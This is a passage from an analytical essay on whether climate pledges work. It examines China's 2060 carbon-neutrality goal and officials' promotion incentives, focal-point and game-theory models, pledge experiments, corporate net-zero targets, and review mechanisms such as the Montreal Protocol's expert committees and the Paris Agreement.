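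The national carbon market, in which companies trade emissions permits, opened in 2021, but the government had announced it in 2017 and would probably have launched it without the 2060 goal. Experts whom Liu and Cui (2025) interviewed for *Bridging the Gap Between China's Climate Ambition and Action* said the market's influence on what companies build and run has so far been uneven, especially where permits are cheap or companies can't pass the cost on. The government will probably extend the market to most energy-intensive industries by 2030.

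### What a target does to a career

The Communist Party appoints provincial leaders and compares them with one another when it decides whom to promote, a system political scientists call a promotion tournament. For decades the surest way to do well in it was to deliver economic growth, so ambitious officials spent money and staff time on that.

In April 2026 the leadership published rules that give carbon targets a formal place in these decisions. Each province now has five main indicators: total carbon emissions, carbon intensity, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. Another nine cover matters such as transport and buildings. A province that misses one main indicator or three of the others fails for the year, according to Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026). According to pv magazine, officials collected points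 under earlier systems. A good result in one area could presumably offset a bad one elsewhere. A failing province now has 30 working days to submit a plan to correct the problem, and the Party considers the results when it appoints and reviews provincial leaders.

Article 5 of the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2026) bases the assessments on the leadership's own climate decisions and on China's NDC targets. A provincial governor can therefore lose a promotion for falling short on commitments that China made to other countries.

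Whether governors take the threat seriously depends on whether they expect Beijing to carry it out. Zhou and Richardson-Barlow (2026), in *Climate promotion tournaments and collaborative governance*, interviewed 102 officials from central ministries and 18 provinces and built a game-theory model from what they heard. In simplified form, a local government makes a real effort on climate if

*x* > C / (N + C)

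where *x* is the chance that Beijing really rewards climate performance, N is what the local government gains from the effort if Beijing does, and C is what the effort costs it if Beijing does not. If N is three times C, a 25% chance is enough. If C is three times N, the chance has to be above 75%. A province that depends on coal and steel has a high C, because cutting emissions there can slow the growth that Beijing might reward instead.

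In the model, both levels of government can settle into working hard on climate or into doing very little. Zhou and Richardson-Barlow simulated it from many starting points, and every run ended in full cooperation, but that result depends on the values they chose for the costs and rewards. The interviews are more informative. Officials described strong effort between 2012 and 2019, when the economy was growing fast, and weak effort from 2020 to 2024, when the pandemic and falling revenues made short-term growth the priority. If the officials are right, local governments competed harder on climate before Xi's pledge than in the four years after it.

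The city of Huangshan was one exception. It had long lagged in economic growth and concentrated instead on environmental and climate performance, which improved its officials' chances of promotion.

The German think tank MERICS doubts that the new rules will change much. Its *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* cites a 2025 review of more than 60 studies, in which officials' promotions correlated most strongly with economic performance and only secondarily with environmental performance. Provinces also draft their own annual targets, although the central planning agency reviews them. MERICS expects provincial leaders to keep putting the economy first unless they see colleagues elsewhere punished.

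### Whether the policies and targets are enough

Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Policy Gaps for Achieving China’s Carbon Neutrality Target*, combined an inventory of the 1+N policies with a survey of experts and a computer model of how the policies interact. They concluded that the package would make carbon dioxide emissions peak soon but would fall short of neutrality for all greenhouse gases, because some policies are too weak and some sectors have none. For almost every policy, the experts also worried that officials might not carry it out properly.

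One reason for that worry is that officials have other goals, such as a secure electricity supply. Qin and Shearer (2026) report in *Built for backup, contracted to run* that coal power companies still have to sign annual contracts in 2026 for 60–70% of the electricity they delivered the year before. This leaves less room for wind and solar. Qin and Shearer estimate that China wasted 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, more than the increase in electricity demand.

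China's targets have risen with each pledge, but from a base that was rising anyway.

| Target | 2016 pledge, for 2030 | Level in 2020 | 2021 pledge, for 2030 | 2025 pledge, for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon intensity since 2005 | 60–65% | 48.4% | More than 65% | None |
| Non-fossil share of energy | About 20% | 15.9% | About 25% | 30% |
| Wind and solar capacity | None | 534 gigawatts (GW) | More than 1,200GW | 3,600GW |
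| Emissions | Carbon dioxide peaks around 2030 | – | Carbon dioxide peaks before 2030 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak |

China's carbon intensity fell by about 4.3% a year between 2005 and 2020. Xi's pledge to cut it to 65% below its 2005 level by 2030 required a fall of only about 3.8% a year after 2020, so when he made the pledge, it required nothing beyond the existing trend. It may still have been harder to keep than it looked, because energy use grew exceptionally fast during the pandemic.

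The wind and solar target for 2035 isn't demanding either. In October 2026 the National Energy Administration announced that capacity had passed 2,000GW, so China had added about 250GW a year since 2020. It can now reach the target of 3,600GW by adding about 175GW a year. The emissions target is harder to judge, because the government has not said how high the peak was or will be, and a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035.

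### Three explanations for what followed

Xi's pledge may have caused policies that China would not otherwise have adopted. The leadership may instead have already chosen clean energy for industrial and security reasons, in which case Xi merely announced the choice. Or the pledge may mainly have given officials in many ministries and provinces a shared goal they could cite when they wanted money, staff or cooperation.

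The goal surprised many officials in ministries and provinces, and the government took another year to write the guiding document. This suggests that ministries and provinces had not already been working towards neutrality, and that the speech did more than summarize existing plans. But a few top leaders could have chosen the goal beforehand and used the speech to tell everyone else. In that case, the same policies might have followed if Xi had announced the goal only at a Party meeting.

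Clean energy was already growing before the pledge, which supports the view that much of the change would have happened without it. By 2020 China had the world's largest wind and solar capacity and had exceeded the 40–45% cut in carbon intensity it promised under the Copenhagen Accord. Capacity has since grown far beyond the 1,200GW target, so officials can't have been building just to meet it. Electric vehicle sales have also grown faster than planned. In 2021 the government wanted about 40% of new vehicles sold in 2030 to run on electricity or other clean energy, and by September 2026 electric models made up 67% of passenger car sales.

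These numbers don't rule out an influence from the more distant 2060 goal, which may have persuaded manufacturers and local governments that clean energy was a safe investment. Liu and Cui report that many local governments backed the same few technologies, which contributed to overcapacity in several clean-energy industries. This roughly fits with officials responding to the same signal, though a profitable industry could have attracted them all without one.

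Chinese leaders have described clean energy as a matter of security. In 2024 Xi called for vigorously developing new energy to solve China's energy problems, but that is weak evidence of his motives when he made the pledge four years earlier.

Coal power approvals are the clearest evidence that the pledge did not impose firm limits. In April 2021 Xi promised to strictly control new coal power projects. Power shortages and blackouts followed in 2021 and 2022, and in 2022 and 2023 the authorities approved more than 100GW of coal power a year, or about two projects a week, according to CREA's *Coal is losing ground but not letting go*. Leaders who cared most about energy security would have readily accepted these approvals, since they could expand coal and renewables together. The approvals also fit the idea that the pledge was a loose shared goal, because provincial governments approve coal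 plants and could interpret the goal as they liked.

Approvals have since fallen to 45GW in 2025, the lowest in four years, and to 8.6GW in the first half of 2026. Qin and Shearer think tighter central scrutiny is starting to reduce them, and a central policy in April 2026 called for control of both the capacity and the output of coal plants. But approvals began falling before that policy, and many coal plants were already running at only about half their capacity, which would normally discourage new ones. Developers still proposed a record 161GW in 2025. *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026) attributes this partly to companies hurrying to get projects approved before the rules tightened. If so, these companies took the climate deadlines seriously and responded by trying to build more coal plants.

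Emissions data are weak evidence of the pledge's effect. Myllyvirta (2026) estimates in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024 and fell by 3.1% year on year in the third quarter of 2026. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate, found slow growth in the previous two years, however, and projects a 0.9% fall for 2026, according to *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (People's Daily, 2026). On either estimate, China has a good chance of keeping its promise to peak before 2030. But the recent falls are due in large part to disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and the slump in construction, neither of which resulted from a climate pledge.

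The evidence best fits a shared goal. The pledge probably led to more planning and monitoring, and eventually to stronger career incentives, while industrial and security motives account for much of the growth in clean energy. This judgment is tentative because the most useful evidence is not public. Drafts of the 2021–2025 plan from before September 2020 would show which policies the leadership had already chosen. Records from the power shortages would show whether anyone defended the climate targets by noting that Xi had announced them to the world.

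If Beijing published each province's targets and annual ratings, researchers could test the career incentives without such records. They could check whether leaders who failed were promoted less often than similar leaders who passed, and whether provinces with stricter targets approved fewer coal plants. The new rules apply from the 2026 assessment year, so it will take several rounds of promotions to find out.

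## How shared targets coordinate expectations

Xi's goal reached officials through a chain of command. A public target can also influence people who take no orders from the government that announced it, if it changes what they expect one another to do. A carmaker will hesitate to build electric cars if it expects few chargers, and a charging company will hesitate to build chargers if it expects few electric cars. If a national target convinces each that the other will invest, both may do so, even though nobody would punish them for not investing.

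### Focal points

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only advantage over the Empire State Building is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling used the term "focal point" for a publicly known option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

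*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) uses Schelling's idea to explain how a law could change behavior without any penalty. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to drive on, and the government announces that drivers should keep left but sets no fine for keeping right. A driver who expects everyone else to keep left will want to do the same, whether or not they respect the government. For this to work, people must know about the announcement and have reason to think others do too. It must also stand out, because one more recommendation among dozens of conflicting ones would change little. In one experiment that McAdams cites, pairs of players had to pick the same one of three equally good options. A suggestion from the experimenters raised their success rate from 40% to 98%.

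Unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, governments and companies usually care which option wins. Focal points can still help if everyone would rather give way than clash. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied a game in which each player wants the other to back down, but both do badly if neither does. Players tended to reach the outcome that a message highlighted, even when they knew a mechanical device had picked the message at random.

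People do resist suggestions that always favor the other side. In another experiment McAdams describes, pairs could divide ten points 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7. When the experimenters kept suggesting the same unequal split, more than half of the players stuck to the equal one. When the experimenters alternated which side they favored, everyone eventually followed the suggestions.

### Two games with the same announcement

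*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) uses two small games to show when friendly words can change behavior. Here the players are two governments, A and B, each choosing between clean technology and fossil fuels. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Coordination game | B chooses clean | B chooses fossil |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses clean | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
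| A chooses fossil | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A believes that B will choose clean with probability *p*, it expects 5*p* from choosing clean and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from choosing fossil. Clean is better when *p* is above 2/3. If each government's *p* is below 2/3, both choose fossil and get 2 each. If both then announce that they will choose clean, and the announcements raise each government's *p* above 2/3, both switch and get 5 each. Neither then wants to go back, because a government that did so alone would get only 4.

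However, the governments might not believe each other's announcements. A government that secretly plans to stay with fossil fuels also has a reason to announce that it will go clean, because it gets 4 if the other government goes clean and 2 if it doesn't. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990.

In the second game, the prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by letting the other do the work.

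| Prisoner's dilemma | B chooses clean | B chooses fossil |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses clean | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A chooses fossil | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now expects 3*p* points from clean and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from fossil, so fossil is better by 2 points whatever *p* is. Even if B's announcement completely convinces A, A still chooses fossil, because it yields 5 points and clean yields 3. The same temptation makes deep tariff cuts hard to sustain in the model of Downs and colleagues.

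Changes in technology can turn the second game into the first. Suppose clean technology gets cheaper, so any government that chooses it gains 1 point. Fossil is still better whatever the other government chooses, by 5 to 4 or by 2 to 1. But suppose governments also gain another 2 points each if they adopt clean technology together, perhaps because they can share supply chains and power lines.

| After both changes | B chooses clean | B chooses fossil |
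|---|---|---|
| A chooses clean | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A chooses fossil | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Clean is now better whenever *p* is above 1/2, so an announcement can matter again. If costs alone had fallen by 3 points, clean would have yielded 6 or 3 points against 5 or 2 for fossil, and both governments would have chosen clean without any announcement. A target can therefore coordinate expectations only when clean technology is worth adopting if enough others adopt it, but not if they don't. This makes the effect hard to detect, because a pledge made shortly before a technology becomes cheap will look successful even if it did nothing.

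Myerson also shows how a relationship can discourage free riding. Suppose the two governments play the prisoner's dilemma and then the coordination game. A government that cheats in the first game gains 2 points, but it loses 3 if the other responds by choosing fossil in the second. Similarly, a government might keep a climate promise to protect its cooperation with other countries on something else. This is a form of enforcement, and it works only if the other government is willing to give up cooperation that it also benefits from.

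### Pledges in the laboratory

The experiments mentioned earlier, where pledging did little to change behavior, both used games in which players could earn more by free riding. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports the first, with 195 German students playing in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

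Each €1 chip contributed in that upper range is worth €0.45 to every player, counting the lower risk. The group gains €2.25, but the contributor loses €0.55. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, while a selfish player keeps the €1 chips.

Players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then made a non-binding pledge and contributed chips in two stages, with everyone's choices visible to the group. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, either after pledging, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

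Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without grading and about 92 when they knew that grading would come after the pledges or at the end. Groups whose target was ten chips higher pledged about ten more chips in total, but contributions rose much less. Contributions averaged about 58 chips without grading and 69 with grading at the end, which lowered the probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. Even that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the other two versions of grading had no clear effect on contributions.

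The groups varied enormously, and their expectations varied with their results.

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Chips that players expected each of the others to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 16.8 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91 | 85 | 14.6 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 11.9 |

Many people will cooperate if they expect others to, so for them the game resembles a coordination game. Players gave about 0.8 more chips for each extra chip they expected the others to give, though this may partly reflect generous people assuming that others are generous too. But high pledges did not guarantee high contributions, since the worst groups gave at most two-thirds of what they had promised. Those groups averaged 1.7 free riders in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the best groups, and players who had been willing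 to cooperate gave less once they saw others holding back.

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) added real penalties in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*. They put 371 participants in Singapore into groups of three, and each player chose how much to produce over 18 rounds. Production earned money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out a player's earnings for the round. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, creating a 60% risk of disaster. The best amount for the group was 19.2 units each, which lowered the risk to 33%.

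After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges. Each player proposed a cap on their own production, the group voted on the caps, and each player decided whether to join the agreement. In some versions, members who exceeded their caps paid a penalty for every extra unit. In others, players awarded one another reputation points, and the researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name.

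| Version | Average production | Average pledged cap | Joined the agreement | Pledged less than they had been producing | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
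| Pledges, penalties and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the differences in production is statistically significant. Players pledged to stay under caps that were higher, on average, than what people produced with no agreement, and they kept those pledges. Penalties further improved compliance, but players could avoid them by pledging little or staying out. There is also weak evidence that peer evaluation made pledges less ambitious.

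These results are strong evidence against pledges as a cure for free riding. They are less informative about problems where governments or companies mainly want to match one another, because neither experiment included a technology that became more attractive as others adopted it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended supplementing the Paris Agreement with agreements that turn parts of the climate problem into coordination games.

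### From 2°C to net zero

The best-known climate target, limiting warming to 2°C, has some features of a good focal point. It is a round number, and governments endorsed it at the UN climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. But it describes a result that all countries produce together and doesn't specify how much each should cut. A government could support the target and still choose almost any pledge, so the target gives governments little basis for predicting what others will pledge. The pledges that followed Copenhagen fell far short of what the target required.

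A target of net zero, or carbon neutrality, by 2050 gives everyone the same end point. A power plant can run for 40 years, so an investor who believed that most governments meant to reach net zero by 2050 would be wary of building a new coal plant today. The monitoring group Net Zero Tracker notes in *About & Contact* (2024) that such targets multiplied especially after the UN climate science panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The number of large listed companies with a target rose from 417 in 2020 to 1,246 in 2026, according to the group's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026). The number of countries rose from 127 to 137, out of 198 countries and territories.

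Many companies chose the same target within six years. They may have converged on a focal point, copied a fashionable phrase, or given the same answer to the same question from investors. If net zero coordinated expectations, we should find that companies changed their investments because they believed others would change theirs.

### New plans or new vocabulary

There is some evidence of real planning. Net Zero Tracker found that 78% of companies with net-zero targets had a plan to meet them, up from 69% a year earlier. It also found that 73% of national targets were in law or formal policy, up from 67%. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive* (2026) reports that an analysis of 51 of the world's largest companies described their planned emissions cuts as ambitious but too small for the Paris goals.

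Most corporate targets are poor, however. Only 11% of companies with a net-zero target met all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. The criteria listed in its *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) include having an interim target, covering all emissions and reporting progress regularly. Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they count emissions. IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) cites research showing that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by a factor of about two. Two companies with identical targets may therefore be promising quite different things, so a supplier can't tell from a net-zero target what either will buy.

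Targets also change. In a Harvard database of corporate targets from 2000 to 2024, 83% of companies that announced an emissions target revised it before the target year (Salvador, 2026, *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*). A revision can make a target stricter, but among the 50 largest listed companies, Net Zero Tracker found that more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening has happened since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. It can be hard to spot because a company may keep its headline pledge but narrow the emissions it covers, as Tatlow (2026) describes in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*.

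The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with UN backing, and its members aimed to align their lending with net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, American banks began to leave, followed by Canadian ones. In October 2025, the remaining members voted to close the alliance. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left.

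One explanation, from focal point theory, is that each departure gave the remaining members less reason to expect others to stay, much as a falling *p* makes fossil fuels the better choice in the coordination game. But membership had also become legally riskier, because some American lawmakers alleged that it broke antitrust law, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Each bank might have left for that reason alone. The banks may also never have had much reason to match one another, since a bank that refuses to finance an oil field may lose the business to a rival. More than a decade after the Paris Agreement, the 36 large banks in TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) were still at an early stage in supporting a low-carbon economy.

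Most targets have survived the backlash so far. Of more than 4,000 governments and companies, 92% had the same or a similar target status in 2026 as in 2025, and the share of large American companies with a net-zero target fell only from 52% to 51%. This could mean companies still expect one another to move towards net zero. It could also mean that keeping a 2050 target requires so little of them that they have no reason to drop it.

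### Where a shared target can help

Net zero is most likely to coordinate behavior in industries where companies gain by moving together. Carmakers and charging companies, for example, depend on each other, and a date for ending petrol car sales is specific enough for both to plan around. A carmaker that ignored the target would gain little if drivers and filling stations were already switching. But coordination is harder when people have already settled on an alternative. McAdams points out that an unenforced instruction to drive on the left would probably fail where everyone already drives on the right, and petrol cars were likewise established first.

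According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), fast progress has been limited to sectors with favorable economics, such as solar power, batteries and electric vehicles. This pattern fits the idea that shared targets coordinate expectations, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people buy clean technology when it is cheap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find companies that invested before the technology paid for itself and show that they did so because they expected others to invest too. Board papers and loan applications might contain that evidence, but few are public.

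A steelmaker that pays more for clean production while its competitors don't faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared net-zero date won't make its steel any cheaper. In steel, the Energy Transitions Commission gives much of the credit for early investment to carbon pricing led by Europe, which raises the cost of staying with fossil fuels whatever competitors have promised.

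## How reporting and review help governments learn

Real governments, unlike those in games like Myerson's, often don't know what they would gain or lose from each choice. A government that promises emission-free steel by 2040 can't be sure which process will work, what it will cost or whether voters will put up with it. Some scholars think pledges are most useful in such cases, as a way of finding out the answers.

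Their proposal is experimentalist governance, which de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe as a cycle:

1. People with a stake in a problem agree that it exists.
2. They set a broad goal and treat it as provisional.
3. Governments, companies or local agencies try their own ways of reaching it.
4. They report their results, and others doing similar work question and compare them.
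5. Everyone revises the goals and the methods in light of the comparison.

An arrangement must include all five steps to count. Local units have a lot of freedom, but they must explain their choices and report results on agreed measures. Pledge and review looks similar in design, but the last two steps may not happen in practice, because governments can file reports for years without anyone comparing them or changing a policy as a result.

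### Why exact targets can fail

*Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor, 2016) accepts that exact, binding agreements work when governments understand their own interests and options, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. In climate policy, governments don't know which measures will work, what they can deliver or how others will react if they fall short. Cautious governments may then prefer no agreement to a binding promise they might not be able to afford.

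Suppose a government would pay up to $2 billion a year to halve emissions from steel. It thinks the cut is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $5 billion, so it refuses a binding target because the average, $3 billion, is more than it would pay. If a trial at one plant then shows that the cost is $1 billion, the government will accept this deeper commitment without any threat of punishment. But the trial could instead show that the cost is $5 billion, and learning does not remove the temptation to free ride.

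### How the Montreal Protocol's committees worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of the cycle. The 1987 treaty required industrialized countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s, and to freeze their use of halons, which are used to put out fires. It also required governments to reassess these controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels.

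According to the UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), 110 experts from 22 countries carried out the first review of the technology through five committees, on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Lambert Kuijpers of the electronics company Philips chaired the refrigeration committee, and Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency chaired the solvents committee. De Búrca and colleagues report that the committees drew their members from regulators, standard-setting bodies and the industries that used the chemicals, partly to prevent capture by special interests. Members visited factories and examined pilot projects. A company that cleans circuit boards with CFCs knows whether a substitute works, and has less reason than a CFC manufacturer to defend the old chemical.

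Today each committee has about 20 members, according to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. They serve as individuals, take no instructions from governments or companies, and disclose their interests every year. They advise on what is feasible but don't recommend policy.

The first committees judged substitutes one use at a time. They found no universal replacement for CFC-113, a solvent that accounted for about 16% of the world's use of the controlled CFCs. But electronics companies could clean parts with water, alcohol or plant-based chemicals, or change their production methods so the parts needed no cleaning. Halons were harder to replace, because no known chemical matched them. Many users did not need halons, though, and the committees thought limiting them to essential uses and managing existing stocks carefully could cut consumption by 50–60% by 1997. Ending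 consumption entirely might mean accepting a higher risk of fire.

The experts concluded in 1989 that the world could cut its use of CFCs by 95–98% by 2000. They assumed that new substitutes would pass toxicity tests, which still had at least two years to run. In June 1990, governments met in London and agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

By the next review, which involved 240 experts from 38 countries, companies had progressed faster than the experts had predicted, and estimated costs had generally fallen. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) recorded that world CFC consumption was already 40% below its 1986 level. The experts thought industrialized countries could nearly eliminate the controlled chemicals between 1993 and 1997. Governments brought the deadlines forward in Copenhagen in 1992.

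| Chemical | 1987 treaty | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Halve by the late 1990s | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No control | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No control | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

These deadlines applied to industrialized countries, while developing countries had longer.

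Exemptions made it easier to agree to a complete ban, because governments could promise one before they knew how to replace every use. In 1991 the experts could not say when asthma inhalers would work without CFCs. The next year, governments adopted rules that let a country ask for an exemption if a use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible and acceptable alternative exists. The relevant committee checks the request and makes a recommendation, and the treaty's members decide at their annual meeting, although De Búrca and colleagues write as if the committees granted exemptions themselves.

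Governments also had reasons besides the committees' work to tighten the controls. The 1987 treaty was based on predictions of ozone loss, but by 1989 scientists had strong evidence that the controlled chemicals were already causing the hole over Antarctica. Industry was also ahead of the rules. In 1991 industrialized countries were on course to halve their CFC use by 1992, three years before the London schedule required it. A sceptic could say that governments were only requiring what companies were already doing.

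That is partly right, but companies may have moved quickly because they expected tighter rules, and the committees could show them how others had managed. The 1991 review found that most remaining barriers to early elimination were more administrative and informational than technical or economic. Sharing experience is a good way to remove such barriers.

### Why cooperation may need a threat

A company that knows how to meet a tougher standard has little reason to tell the regulator. *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel 2023), an interview about Sabel's work with Victor, discusses how California's air pollution regulator dealt with this problem. It threatened carmakers with demanding standards that would take effect over several years, but offered to meet with the companies regularly and tighten or relax the standards as evidence came in. A carmaker that said nothing risked a standard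 that suited its rivals' technology, so each had a reason to talk.

Sabel calls such a threat a penalty default, an unattractive outcome that applies if the parties fail to cooperate. He compares it to a divorce judge who will divide a couple's assets in a way that disrupts both their lives, unless they share the information needed for a better settlement.

The threat works only if people believe it. Suppose the car industry gets 5 points if it stays silent and the regulator backs down, 1 point if it stays silent and the regulator imposes the harsh standard, and 3 points if it cooperates. If the industry thinks the regulator will carry out the threat with probability *q*, it expects

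5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*

from staying silent. Cooperating is better only when *q* is above 1/2.

The Montreal Protocol had a penalty default too, because it restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. China had recently invested in factories to make these chemicals, which gave it a reason to stay out. According to Sabel, the decisive argument for joining was that China could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries. Rich countries also paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch to alternatives if they prepared detailed plans.

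Sabel and Victor concede part of the sceptics' case. They call penalties for failure essential and doubt that governments will solve climate change out of altruism. Unlike the punishment in the tariff model, their penalty default is meant mainly for those who refuse to take part or to share information in good faith. A government that tries a policy, fails and reports honestly should escape it. In practice the difference may be small, because Sabel and Victor also want countries to use trade measures against those that don't make comparable efforts to cut emissions. That is much closer to the enforcement Downs and colleagues had in mind.

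Self-set pledges usually carry no penalties, so the threat would have to come from elsewhere, such as a large importing country. De Búrca and colleagues also count consumer boycotts and widely held norms as possible substitutes. Including norms makes the theory harder to test, since almost every successful agreement is supported by some norm.

### Whether Montreal was an easy case

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that climate policy lacks. UNEP noted in 1989 that North America, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80% of the consumption of the controlled chemicals. A small number of companies made most of them. Substitutes were readily available for many uses, and some saved money. If these conditions explain the treaty's success, governments can't reproduce it by copying its committees.

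Sabel thinks the ozone problem looks easy only in hindsight. In his account, experts during the negotiations expected to find working substitutes for only about half of the products that threatened the ozone layer, and scientists did not yet fully understand why the ozone was disappearing. The committees' uncertainty about halons and untested CFC substitutes supports him. But two years after governments signed the treaty, the experts thought that almost all CFC use could end by 2000, which suggests that many solutions were within reach. Sabel himself calls decarbonizing the economy a vastly more complex task. A refrigerator company can change its coolant and stay in business, but a coal mine has no comparable option.

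Climate policy also only partly meets the theory's own conditions for success. De Búrca and colleagues expect experimentalist governance to work best when governments agree on the basic aim but can't write complete rules for reaching it, and to struggle when governments are deeply divided over who should bear the costs and no penalty default is available. Sabel and Zeitlin add that one powerful participant may be able to veto everyone else's solutions. Governments broadly agree that they should limit warming, but for decades they have argued about who should pay. The theory may therefore suit single industries better than the climate negotiations as a whole.

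### Why the Paris Agreement teaches less

Sabel and Victor welcomed the flexibility of the Paris Agreement, but in 2016 they called the first pledges "a mess". The pledges had no standard format, which made them hard to compare. Some governments used them mainly to celebrate their own plans, and nearly all submitted them too late for others to learn from. Sabel and Victor wanted governments to describe the policies they were trying, including risky ones that might fail, as well as their promises.

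They thought review was just as weak. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so any country can block a tougher system. They suggested that willing countries, such as Denmark, Ireland, Norway and Uruguay, volunteer for serious reviews outside the UN. China had already invited the World Bank and the International Energy Agency to review its economic and energy policies. China's example also shows that governments can learn from review without making a pledge, so evidence that review works doesn't necessarily show that pledges do.

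Since 2016, governments have agreed on common reporting rules, and experts have reviewed more than a hundred national reports. Reviewers can tell a government that its emissions data have gaps. But as Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland point out in *Understanding Pledge and Review*, they are still not allowed to assess whether a country's pledge, or its policies for meeting it, are adequate. ENSURED (2025), a research project on global governance, reported that a growing agenda and ever-larger annual conferences increasingly overwhelm the UN climate process.

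### What reviewers achieve in other fields

Human rights committees have been reviewing governments for much longer. In *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights*, de Búrca argues that the UN treaties on the rights of women, children and disabled people work in an experimentalist way. They set broad standards, and each country decides how to apply them. Governments and campaigners then report to an expert committee, which makes non-binding recommendations and often follows up on them. The disability treaty gives disabled people and their organizations a formal role in this process.

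De Búrca cites studies in which countries that ratified these treaties had better human rights if they had some political freedom and an active civil society. Campaigners and officials in those countries also tended to deal regularly with the committees. She takes this as evidence that the treaties work because of the experimentalist cycle. But the same pattern would appear if activists were simply using the treaties to pressure governments, as Simmons argued, or if freer countries both took the committees more seriously and treated people better. It would be evidence of learning if a government changed a policy because it saw another method work elsewhere.

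Raiser and colleagues searched more widely, for research on five review systems: those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the IMF, the UN Human Rights Council, the UN human rights treaty committees and the International Labour Organization (ILO). They selected 78 of 3,552 papers and identified six factors that influence how well review works. The table sets these beside the Paris Agreement.

| Factor | Findings from the five systems | The Paris Agreement |
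|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Varied sources help, but many governments lack the capacity to report well | Detailed reports, with help for poorer countries |
| Experts or other governments as reviewers | Experts are better at teaching, governments at applying pressure | Uses both, but neither is meant to be harsh |
| Repetition | Effects build up over time, especially if reviewers check on earlier advice | Regular reviews, with follow-up only on technical points |
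| Resources | Every system except the IMF's is short of money or staff | The UN climate secretariat had about a sixth of the IMF's budget |
| Openness | Published findings help campaigners press governments | Public reports, but campaigners may only observe the discussions between governments |
| Practical advice | Recommendations are often too vague to act on | Reviewers may not judge whether pledges and policies are adequate |

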